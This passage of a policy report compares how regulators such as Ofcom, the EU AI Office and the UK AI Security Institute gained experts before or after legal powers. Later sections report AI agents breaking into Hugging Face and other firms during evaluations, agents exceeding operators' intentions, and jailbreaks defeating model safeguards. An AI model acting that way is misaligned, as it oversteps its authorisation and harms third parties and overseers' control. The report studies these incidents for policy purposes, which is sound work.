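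Ofcom originally planned to start charging companies fees in 2024-25, but told MPs in December 2023 that it would not start until 2026-27. It would also recover its set-up costs over three to five years, starting in 2027-28. Companies could therefore still be paying for Ofcom's 2021 work more than ten years later. In effect, the Treasury lent Ofcom money against fees that Parliament had not yet approved. If the bill had failed, the government would have had no obvious way to recover the £56 million from industry.

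### The people Ofcom hired

Ofcom first needed policy staff to support the bill and corporate staff to set up its operations, so many of its early recruits were not technical specialists. Corporate roles made up 44% of hires in 2021-22. Ofcom planned to retrain some policy staff as supervisors once the regime began.

Ofcom also hired people with experience of content moderation, machine learning, data analysis, human rights and regulation. They came from companies such as Google and Meta, other regulators, the National Crime Agency, the child protection charity NSPCC, and the Internet Watch Foundation, which tackles child sexual abuse images online.

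Dawes told the Public Accounts Committee that recruitment "has not been easy, but it has been easier than I expected." She said Ofcom's salaries were only slightly higher than elsewhere in the public sector. She thought people joined for the mission and because an independent regulator gave them a chance to change an industry they had worked in for years. A few had already gone back to that industry. Dawes had an interest in presenting recruitment as a success, and she gave no figures for departures, but Ofcom did hire broadly on schedule. Her explanation also supports the claim that authority attracts experts, although most of these recruits joined when Ofcom had been promised that authority but did not yet have it.

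The National Audit Office concluded that Ofcom had made a good start. Its main staffing concerns were that Ofcom had not secured money for the extra people it needed and had to plan how to keep its skills up to date with new technology. Ofcom was still developing automated tools to monitor the more than 100,000 services that the law might cover. The National Audit Office also found gaps in the data that Ofcom and the government would need to judge whether the law worked.

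MPs on the Public Accounts Committee agreed in *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (February 2024) that Ofcom had made a good start. They thought Ofcom had benefited from the time to prepare, but warned that people might not notice a difference for years, according to SCL's *This Week’s Techlaw News Round-up* (2024). They also expected people to be disappointed that Ofcom could not act on individual complaints. At the hearing, Dawes had admitted that Ofcom had no system for telling people later whether their complaint had contributed to any action. Hiring more specialists would not have allowed Ofcom to act on individual complaints, because Parliament had deliberately not given it that power.

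Ofcom continued to grow after the Act, but the published figures for its staff count different groups of people.

| Date | Staff | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 346 | Full-time equivalent staff working on online safety across Ofcom |
| 2023/24 | 189 | Full-time equivalent posts in the Online Safety Group only |
| November 2025 | 283 | People assigned to the Online Safety Group only |
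| 2025/26 | About 550 | Full-time staff, probably across Ofcom |

The figure of 189 comes from a minister, Clark (2025), in *Ofcom*, who said it excluded people working on online safety in other teams, such as legal, enforcement and research. Placing it between 346 and 550 would wrongly suggest that Ofcom lost almost half its online safety staff after the Act passed and then nearly tripled them. Another minister, Narayan (2025), in *Internet*, gave the figure of 550 and said these staff worked in Ofcom's "online safety directorate". But Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) counted only 283 people in its Online Safety Group that November, so the minister's figure must include other teams.

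Measured on the same basis, the group grew by about half between 2023/24 and November 2025. If the 346 and the 550 cover the same kinds of staff, the wider count has risen by about 60% since March 2023, and more than 60% of the current workforce was in place before the Act.

Ofcom's budget for direct online safety costs in 2025/26 was £72.6 million, but in March 2026 the minister, Narayan (2026), gave a projection of £92 million for the same year in *Internet*. He put total spending since 2020 at £281.3 million, about £23 million more than the sum of that projection and Ofcom's own figures for earlier years. He may have included shared overheads, but he did not explain the difference.

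### Enforcement and the complaint that Ofcom was slow

The prospect of the law had some effect before Ofcom could enforce it. In 2023 Ofcom contacted a website that encouraged suicide, and the site announced that it was blocking British users. Ofcom had not needed a fine or a court order, though the site could easily lift the block.

Ofcom began enforcing the Act in spring 2025. It opened an investigation into a suicide forum in April, followed in May by investigations into two pornography sites and an app for making fake nude images. By then it had 60 to 70 supervision staff working with about 50 companies. In 2025/26, its first year with full online safety powers, Ofcom investigated nearly 100 services and issued 18 fines, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). It also reported that companies including X, Telegram, Discord and Reddit had introduced effective age checks for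 adult or potentially harmful content.

By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), gave these figures in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. He explained that Ofcom had started with small, risky services, mostly based overseas, and that some had structured themselves to avoid enforcement. If a company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom may have to find its owners abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment.

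A company may obey the law without paying its fine, though. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for not having age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and the provider introduced the checks. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service that keeps breaching its duties, but not just because a provider has not paid a fine. Griffiths asked Parliament to consider changing this. He also wanted Ofcom to be able to seek orders against sites that had stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again.

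Ofcom's enforcement has only recently reached the largest companies. The regulator opened its *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026) on the day Griffiths wrote his letter. Companies of this size can afford both to pay fines and to fight them. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, said in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week as one of two lawyers against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

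Campaigners and parliamentarians think Ofcom has been too slow. In April 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in memory of a 14-year-old who took her own life, called Ofcom's implementation of the Act a "disaster". The Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) noted criticism of Ofcom's approach as "slow" and "reactive". Parts of the Act are not yet in force, and *The role and effectiveness of Ofcom* (Booth, 2026) gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

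The law itself caused some of the delay, because Ofcom could not enforce the main duties until it had consulted on the codes and sent them to ministers to put before Parliament. Cheshire said writing codes for a year and a half had made Ofcom look inactive to outsiders. He did not think Ofcom was too big, but said it would need more resources, particularly to enforce a planned ban on social media for children.

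Several people who helped create the Act blame Ofcom's caution. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the 2019 white paper, said in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that the Act allowed "more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, argued that Ofcom was wrong to deny that companies had a duty to look for illegal content proactively. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Act, had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions, but noticed that it had concentrated on the measures the Act specifically mentioned, such as age checks.

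If they are right, hundreds of staff were not enough for Ofcom to use its powers fully. A frontier AI regulator could have the same problem. Its researchers might establish that a model is dangerous, but its lawyers might advise against an order the developer would challenge in court.

In October 2026 Ofcom reported no significant change in the share of children encountering harmful content since the child safety duties took effect in July 2025. Wright replied that new harms keep appearing, so an unchanged share might hide some progress. The duties had also been in force for little more than a year. Early hiring let Ofcom produce its codes on time, but there is no good evidence yet that the codes have made children safer.

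### A promise that paid for early hiring

Ofcom did most of its early online safety hiring after the government had committed to legislating but before the Act gave it powers. Its online safety team had at most a few dozen people when ministers decided to legislate and chose Ofcom as the regulator, and it did not have to wait for Royal Assent to recruit more. Ofcom's experience therefore fits neither a simple model of hiring experts first nor one of legislating first. The Competition and Markets Authority prepared for its digital markets powers in a similar way.

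Ofcom could hire staff early because the government had credibly promised a law. Before publishing a draft bill, the government named Ofcom as the regulator, accepted a plan for its staffing and released the money. The Treasury could expect to recover the money through fees, and recruits could expect to enforce the law they were preparing for. Companies had a reason to meet officials who would soon be able to fine them, and by March 2023 Ofcom had met more than 70 service providers.

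A promise of this kind lets a government hire and legislate at the same time. If officials learn while Parliament debates the bill, and can use what they learn in the codes, the government gets part of *Q*, the gain in quality from waiting, without postponing the bill. Ofcom's experience also suggests that a regulator can begin to build the expertise counted under *E* before it has its legal powers.

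Ofcom is only one case, and nobody can know how many people it would have hired without a promised law. The Frontier AI Taskforce shows that ministers can pay for people to test models without promising to legislate. But Ofcom was hiring people to write codes, supervise companies and investigate breaches, and a government has little reason to employ such people unless it expects to have rules for them to enforce.

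In 2023, the government made no comparable promise for frontier AI. It named no regulator and set no date. No existing body could borrow against future fees, and a lawyer who wanted to enforce rules on AI developers had no employer to apply to. Ministers could have changed that by choosing a regulator and publishing a draft bill, without passing an Act.

But the promise has to be believable, which limits the government's freedom to change its mind. That was a real drawback for ministers who were unsure whether frontier AI needed a law. If they had appointed a regulator in 2023 and then decided against legislating, they would have had to explain why they had hired investigators without a law to enforce.

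### Differences between Ofcom and a frontier AI regulator

Ofcom was an established regulator with lawyers, economists and some technologists before it took on online safety, and Dawes said this was why it could move quickly. Ofcom could also set its own salaries and already had income from spectrum licences. DSIT had none of these advantages when it set up the Taskforce under civil service pay rules. A new AI regulator would have had to build payroll, management and legal teams as well as find specialists, but ministers could have avoided much of this by giving the job to an existing regulator such as Ofcom.

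The specialists Ofcom wanted were also easier to find. Large platforms had for many years employed people to moderate content and keep users safe, and charities and the police had relevant experience too. Ofcom could recruit them at close to normal public sector salaries, while the Taskforce had to compete with offers ten times as high. Ofcom's success is therefore weak evidence that a promised law would have attracted frontier researchers.

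Ofcom's hiring is better evidence about the other staff an AI regulator needs. Rough guesses for a minimal bill put the regulator at about 80 staff, a little under half of them caseworkers, investigators, lawyers and security staff. Ofcom hired hundreds of people for similar or less specialised work, so an AI regulator could plausibly have filled those posts once a law was promised.

Ofcom's funding arrangement would be harder to copy for an AI regulator. At Ofcom's rate, a regulator costing £20 million a year would need fees from companies that together earned roughly £67 billion to £100 billion from the services it regulated. Frontier developers earned far less than that from their models in 2023. An AI regulator would have needed a much higher rate, a government grant or fees based on the companies' wider business. The Treasury might also have hesitated to lend against fees from so few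 companies.

Ofcom opened its first investigations under the Act about 52 months after ministers confirmed its appointment. If the government had committed to a frontier AI law in November 2023 and moved at the same pace, enforcement would have begun in March 2028. People who wanted to hire first could object that models would be very different by then. But the long wait weakens their case for delaying the commitment, because a regulator appointed in 2023 would have had more than four years to find the experts it needed to enforce the law.

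An AI bill could probably have moved faster than the Online Safety Act, which raised difficult arguments about free speech, covered perhaps 100,000 services and required Ofcom to produce more than 50 regulatory documents. A short bill for about six developers would have needed far fewer documents. Its drafters could also have followed the example of the video-sharing rules by starting with notification and incident reporting, then adding the other duties as the regulator recruited more specialists.

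## Other regulators that gained experts before, with or after their powers

Ofcom hired early because ministers had promised it a law, but other regulators gained their experts in a different order. Britain's first drug safety committee and its first licensing body for embryo research both worked for years without legal powers. The EU set up an AI regulator the same summer its AI law came into force. England's Building Safety Regulator had to approve tall buildings before it had enough people to check the designs.

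### Drug safety before the Medicines Act

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused thousands of severe birth defects before its makers withdrew it in 1961. No British authority then had to check a new medicine before it went on sale. In April 1963, ministers told Parliament that they would appoint an independent Committee on Safety of Drugs (Hansard, 1963). It would assess a company's toxicity tests before doctors tried a new drug on patients and the trtrial results before the drug went on general sale, then collect reports of side effects. Companies would take part voluntarily.

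Two members of the group that had proposed the committee dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough. The government replied that it was already reviewing the law, that a bill on such a large subject would take time, and that "action on the safety of drugs should not wait upon this legislation". Ministers in 1963 therefore appointed experts because legislation would be slow, whereas Sunak's government delayed legislation because it had too few experts. But ministers did not hurry to legislate in the 1960s either. In 1966 the health minister, Kenneth Robinson, was still promising a bill "when Parliamentary time permits" (Hansard, 1966). The 2023 white paper used almost the same words about the duty it promised.

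The committee began work in January 1964 with very few people. By the end of 1965 it had six doctors, three pharmacists and a small administrative staff (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018, *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*). *Red taping drugs* (1970), a Spectator opinion article by a former assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal*, reported that final decisions on marketing took under three months on average. If something in an application looked wrong, the committee's medical assessors rang the company instead of waiting for the next meeting. According to the article, companies obeyed the committee even though it had no powers, because the government would have had to legislate if they had defied it.

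Robinson had attacked the voluntary scheme when ministers first proposed it. But when he introduced the Medicines Bill in February 1968, he told MPs that without the committee's four years of experience "it would have been a less good Bill", according to Hansard's *Medicines Bill*. This is good evidence for *Q*, the gain in a law's quality from waiting, because Robinson had been a critic of the scheme. But a minister whose bill is late also has good reason to find advantages in the delay, so the evidence isn't perfect.

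Robinson said the experience had shown the need for flexibility. The bill left the number and make-up of the expert committees open, and he planned to merge their staff with the new licensing staff so that companies could keep dealing with people who knew the committees' views. Maurice Macmillan, replying for the opposition, complained that the minister wanted "very wide discretionary powers". After four years of learning, the government produced an enabling act that left much of the detail to later orders. The experts' advice in this case favoured a less precise law, although people who want to wait for experts often hope for a more precise one.

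The committee wanted a law too. It reported in 1965 that, thanks to the manufacturers, its lack of powers had not hampered it, but that the arrangements should have the permanence of legislation. The original proposal had also envisaged a voluntary system first and a statutory one in time, as a speaker recalled in the House of Lords in July 1968 (Hansard, 1968). Even so, the Act passed five years after the decision to set up the committee and took effect three years later. A frontier AI law on that timetable, starting from November 2023, would pass in 2028 and take effect in 2031.

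Olszynko-Gryn and colleagues dispute The Spectator's view that the committee had not made "a single important boob". They cite Primodos, a hormone pill that doctors gave women as a pregnancy test. In 1967 the paediatrician Isabel Gal suggested that such pills might cause spina bifida. Bill Inman, who was in charge of side effects at the committee, privately agreed that the pills were "not essential", since a urine test did the same job. The manufacturer went on selling Primodos in Britain until 1978, although several other countries had acted sooner. A government expert group concluded in 2017 that the evidence did not support a causal link with birth defects. The historians leave that question aside and argue that regulators had no good reason to tolerate even a small risk from a redundant drug.

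Some of the committee's weaknesses came from its dependence on goodwill. Inman preferred to settle problems privately, and when a drug for widening blood vessels was found to cause jaundice, the company withdrew it with little publicity. A colleague later argued that publicity would have shown doctors why reporting side effects mattered. Doctors reported perhaps 10% of the serious reactions they saw. But the Act did not solve the Primodos problem, because its checks applied to new drugs and left thousands of older ones on sale. Officials started reviewing the older drugs in 1975 and finished in 1990.

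Statutory powers did not guarantee enough staff. The 1987 *Study of Control of Medicines* found that the Medicines Act had "stood the test of time well" but that the licensing office was showing signs of overload, because applications had risen faster than its workforce. The economists Hartley and Maynard (1982) had already discussed returning to the voluntary scheme.

Nine doctors and pharmacists could do this work because companies ran the tests and the committee only had to read the results. Animal toxicity studies and clinical trials were established methods, although thalidomide had exposed gaps in them. Frontier AI had no comparable tests in 2023, so a committee of nine could not have done the same job by reading developers' safety reports.

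### Embryo research and the twelve years

Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee beside Hogarth in September 2023. She compared AI with IVF. The first IVF baby was born in 1978 and Parliament legislated in 1990. Innes said Britain "had the luxury of 12 years and the Warnock report" to design a careful regime for IVF, but that "we do not have 12 years" for AI.

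She was right about the pace of AI, but the careful thinking about embryology had taken much less than 12 years. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and it reported in 1984. Its 63 recommendations included a statutory licensing body and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation, according to Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, an account of a talk by the gynaecologist Peter Braude. An AI inquiry that started in November 2023 and worked at the same speed would have finished by the end of 2025.

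The next six years were spent mainly on politics. In February 1985 a bill from the MP Enoch Powell won its second reading by 238 votes to 66. It would have outlawed embryo research by making it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient. Opponents made long speeches until the bill ran out of time, and Braude, whose own research was at stake, gathered scientists and clinicians to brief MPs through the night. Parliament may try to pass its own law while a government waits to legislate. The experts who helped to prevent a crude law here worked in universities and hospitals, and the state did not have to hire them.

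In March 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded a Voluntary Licensing Authority as a stopgap until Parliament legislated. According to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, a guide to its archive, clinics and researchers applied for a licence and described what they planned to do, and members of the authority normally visited them before it made a decision. The authority had no legal power to close a clinic. It continued inspecting and licensing until the statutory regulator replaced it, by which time Britain had about six years' experience of this work.

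The Warnock report led to the UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The Act has lasted for more than 35 years, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics credits to the report's ethical groundwork. But the council now wants the government to update the Act because new science is testing its limits.

This is the most successful case of expertise coming first, but it is a poor match for the shortage of 2023. The 14-day limit settled a moral disagreement, and inspectors could enforce it without predicting how an embryo would develop. Much of Warnock's contribution was judgement about values, which Mittelstadt thought Parliament could already apply to AI. Waiting did help in one way. While Parliament was debating the framework, a London hospital announced the first births after genetic testing of embryos, and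 Braude thought the news did much to reduce hostility to research.

### The Competition and Markets Authority's Digital Markets Unit

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began hiring data scientists and engineers for a new data unit in 2018. In April 2021 it opened a Digital Markets Unit to prepare for rules on the largest technology companies, three years before Parliament passed them. The unit had about 60 staff by 2022. In May 2022 the government promised only a draft bill for the coming session, and for a while it seemed the unit might have no law to enforce.

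Ministers introduced the full bill in April 2023, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act received Royal Assent in May 2024. The Act lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. These powers took effect on 1 January 2025. The CMA opened its first investigation, into Google's search business, two weeks later and designated Google in October, just within the nine months the Act allows. It designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms the same month.

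An authority that had to start hiring on 1 January could hardly have kept to that timetable. But a designation changes nothing for users until the CMA sets requirements, and it only began consulting on the first requirements for Google's search business in January 2026, almost five years after the unit opened.

The CMA's example helps the hire-first side on one point, because the CMA built a technical team under civil service rules. But it could already compel companies to give it information for market studies, and had obtained search data from Google and Microsoft for its 2020 study of online advertising. Its specialists could therefore study the companies' own records while they waited for the new Act, whereas the Frontier AI Taskforce could see only what developers agreed to show it.

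### The EU AI Office

The EU's approach was close to passing an Act early and applying its duties later. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened in June 2024, and the AI Act came into force that August. Duties on the developers of these models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The office therefore had a law, a budget and just over two years to recruit experts before it could enforce the duties.

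The EU's AI Office grew more slowly than the Commission had planned. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would start work with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About half a year before the AI Act's duties on models began, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff, of whom about 30 were working on the Act. After one year the office had just over 100 (data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*). It took two years to reach its planned starting size, with 145 staff in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

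Half of those 145 people worked on other things, such as robotics and AI in healthcare. A Commission official told Soares that the regulation and compliance team had 34 staff and the AI safety team 38. Journalists and campaigners often quoted lower figures because they counted only one team, as Stan (2026) did in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Together the two teams had 72 staff, close to the rough guesses of about 80 for a minimal British bill, but the EU's law covers more companies and imposes more duties on them.

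Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the causes in the autumn of 2025. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax on them. That is good pay in most sectors, but technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than a million dollars. Rigid pay scales left managers little room to offer more. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and the office was under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime.

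Senior posts stayed empty the longest. The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it began setting up. Both posts were still vacant when Transformer published its article. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the summer of 2026 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

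The office attracted some strong researchers, including one from Google and one from Britain's AI Security Institute. But at least two people left the office for the institute in 2025, even though the office was about to gain legal powers and the institute had none. This counts against the claim that authority attracts experts, but only weakly, because two people are a small sample and the institute could pay more, hire people of almost any nationality and draw on a starting budget more than twice as large. The comparison suggests that pay and hiring rules can easily outweigh whatever attraction legal authority has.

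By the spring of 2026 the safety team had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave that figure in a parliamentary reply, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The official's count in July was 38. In June the Commission also appointed 60 outside experts to advise on enforcement (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

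From 2 August the office could demand documents, evaluate models, require access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It used the first of these powers on 24 August, when it sent model providers formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models might pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. The AI Security Institute had more technical staff than the office but no power to make developers answer its questions.

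The hardest test had come in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The Act requires companies to guard against losing control of their models but generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In October, Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and noted that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. In late November, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning the two companies. On 4 December, the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026),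 citing Bloomberg, still said the companies could expect investigations. Four months after its powers began, the office had asked questions but had not fined either company over the incidents.

British ministers could cite the exemption as the kind of mistake they wanted to avoid, since changing an EU law takes years. But more experts might not have helped. Lawmakers exempted testing to protect research, and few specialists were warning in 2023 that a model might attack another company during its own evaluation. The EU could at least put formal questions to the companies while lawyers argued about the exemption.

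Staffing remains the more immediate problem. Voss had wanted more than 200 people implementing the rules, and in autumn 2026 he said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission proposed 38 more posts for the office, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the jobs the Commission had begun to advertise were contract positions. The AI Act did not bring the secure funding and long careers that supporters of legislating first expect from a law, because it gave the office duties but left its staffing to the annual budget and the Commission's personnel rules.

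### The Building Safety Regulator

The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in June 2017. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which created a Building Safety Regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive, the body that regulates workplace safety. The executive had been preparing for the role since 2020. From October 2023, anyone in England who wanted to build a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high needed the new regulator's approval before starting work.

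The regulator was supposed to decide on a new building within 12 weeks, but by mid-2025 approval was taking about 36 weeks on average. Developers with finished designs and borrowed money could not start work, while the government wanted 1.5 million new homes.

In December 2025, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee reported that it supported the stricter regime but found the delays unacceptable. The country was short of building inspectors and fire engineers, and the regulator had to assemble a separate team for each application, largely from councils, fire services and private firms. Applicants were also at fault because many submitted designs that did not show how the building would meet the rules, though the committee thought the regulator had given them too little guidance. Small jobs, such as refitting a bathroom in a tall block, also took up specialists' time.

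The regulator still lacked specialists after it gained legal powers and income. Money was not the main obstacle, since it could charge applicants for the hours it spent on their applications, but an experienced building inspector takes years to train. This is the strongest British evidence for having experts in place before a duty begins. It does not show that Parliament should have delayed the Act. The Act only became a problem for builders when ministers brought the approval duty into force for every tall residential building in England, and ministers could have started with the tallest or riskiest.

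In June 2025 the government announced new leaders, more than 100 extra staff and a faster process for new buildings, in which the regulator's own specialists would handle applications. In January 2026 it moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive. The regulator reported that applications in the new process were moving much faster than the old ones. Hiring probably helped, but the process, management and guidance changed in the same few months, so nobody can separate their effects.

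The shortage did more harm because nobody could build without approval, so every missing inspector added to the queue. A frontier AI licensing scheme would have had the same weakness. A short-staffed regulator that could only issue stop orders would cause fewer delays but miss more dangers, so it would worry ministers concerned about innovation less than an understaffed licensing body would, and people concerned about catastrophe more.

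### What the order explains

| Regulator | Experts started | Powers began | Staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1964 | 1971 | 9 doctors and pharmacists in 1965 | Quick decisions and a flexible law, but little control of older drugs |
| Embryo research | 1985 | 1991 | No reliable figure | A law that has lasted over 35 years |
| Digital markets | 2021 | 2025 | About 60 in 2022 | First designations on time |
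| EU AI Office | 2024 | 2026 | 72 in its two main teams in 2026 | Formal questions within weeks, but no fine over the summer's incidents by early December |
| Building safety | 2020 | 2023 | Too few inspectors and engineers | Approvals took three times the target |

All of these regulators had at least two years between starting to prepare and using their main powers, but a longer period did not reliably lead to a better result. The Building Safety Regulator had more time than the EU AI Office and had worse problems. It mattered more whether enough specialists existed and how many each decision required. The drug safety committee needed a few people to read a file, while the Building Safety Regulator needed a team of engineers for every tower.

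Expert bodies without legal powers worked well when the organisations they oversaw expected a law to follow. Drug manufacturers knew that defiance would bring legislation sooner, and fertility clinics knew that the Warnock report had recommended a statutory regulator. In 2023, AI developers had less reason to expect a law. If the medicines precedent supports setting up the Taskforce before legislating, it also supports a firmer promise of legislation than ministers gave.

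Five cases cannot show that the order in which regulators gained experts and powers caused any of these results. The cases are included because they are well documented and each side can cite some of them, so they are not a fair sample of regulators. A voluntary body that companies ignored might have closed within a year and left few records. Governments also tend to choose voluntary schemes where the industry is already willing to cooperate, and to impose strict duties after a disaster, as they did after Grenfell. The voluntary schemes may therefore look better than the building regime partly because their industries were easier to regulate. A better test would compare similar regulators set up at about the same time, some of which gained experts first and others powers first. For frontier AI, the closest comparison is between the EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute, but they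 differ in pay, budget, nationality rules and purpose as well as legal powers.

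## What the AI Security Institute achieved without legal powers, and why no law followed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than a hundred technical staff and has tested leading models before their release. Yet in the three years since 2023, Parliament has passed no law on frontier developers, and AISI can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. If a lack of experts was what stopped the government from legislating in 2023, hiring them should have brought a law closer.

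### A hundred experts without a statute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" by October 2026.

| Date | Technical staff | Money announced |
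|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 1 | £100 million for the Taskforce |
| September 2023 | 10 | |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | |
| October 2026 | More than 100 | A further £120 million for AISI |

These totals imply that AISI added a net two or three technical staff a month, roughly, both before and after May 2024. Narayan's "experts" may include people whom the earlier count of researchers left out. Even so, AISI does not seem to have run out of recruits after hiring the most willing candidates, as it might have if the mission appealed to only a few dozen people.

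At that pace AISI would have passed 45 technical staff around the end of 2024. By the rough guesses for a minimal bill, the state would need 45 frontier specialists, including those who would advise on stopping a release. After that, ministers could hardly have argued that the state lacked the people to run such a law, although they would have had to take many of them off research or hire replacements.

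The government also continued to fund the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million, alongside £165 million for protection against biological threats. Both AISI figures in the table are single sums rather than annual budgets, so they do not show how fast its spending grew. Still, a Labour Chancellor chose to expand a body that a Conservative prime minister had founded, although no statute required it. Supporters of legislating first had predicted that a body like this would be insecure without an Act. So far it has not been, though a future Chancellor could cut its budget without changing the law.

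AISI's work gave ministers a much clearer picture of frontier models than they had in 2023. In April 2024 it tested publicly available language models on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, working autonomously, and how well their safeguards held up. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safety training, could defeat those safeguards. Two years later it found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were ahead of that trend, according to *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Testers usually measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need for it.

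A doubling every five months makes the tasks about twelve times as long over the roughly 18 months from late 2024 to May 2026, and about five times as long over the year that a large bill can spend in Parliament. This supports the old worry that a detailed law would soon be out of date. It also makes it hard to see when the condition ministers set in February 2024, that understanding of the risk "has matured", could be met.

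AISI's influence also spread abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent testers now use Inspect, AISI's publicly available testing software. They also report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies and that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. That last figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because finding a vulnerability only helps the public if the developer fixes it, and the developer's own testers might have found some of them anyway.

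AISI made mistakes despite its expertise. In a statement to Parliament in September 2026, Narayan described several incidents that summer in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and AISI had reported one, involving an agent it had deliberately given internet access. Narayan said that following existing security advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and monitoring the agents comprehensively would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings. It is now restricting internet access and monitoring its tests as they run.

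The incident gives some support to people who feared a hasty access law in 2023. If AISI could lose control of an agent after three years of practice, a new team handling companies' unreleased models under a rushed statute might have done worse. But this is a reason for the law to set security conditions for testers, most of which would have come from ordinary cyber security, which the government already knew well.

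### Access that depended on permission

Companies promised at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Six months later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused. The Ada Lovelace Institute counted three such companies that year.

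In his progress report that May, Hogarth described "real engagement" from leading companies and said AISI had tested one frontier model before its release. The two accounts are compatible, because one developer can cooperate while another does not. AISI needed the companies' goodwill, so it had a reason to praise the cooperative one and say little about the rest. It could have named the companies that refused without any new law, but doing so might have annoyed people whose permission it still needed.

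The voluntary system faced a more serious problem in September 2026, this time from a government. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared models with partners. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

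Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, announcing that only a set of American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for testing. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

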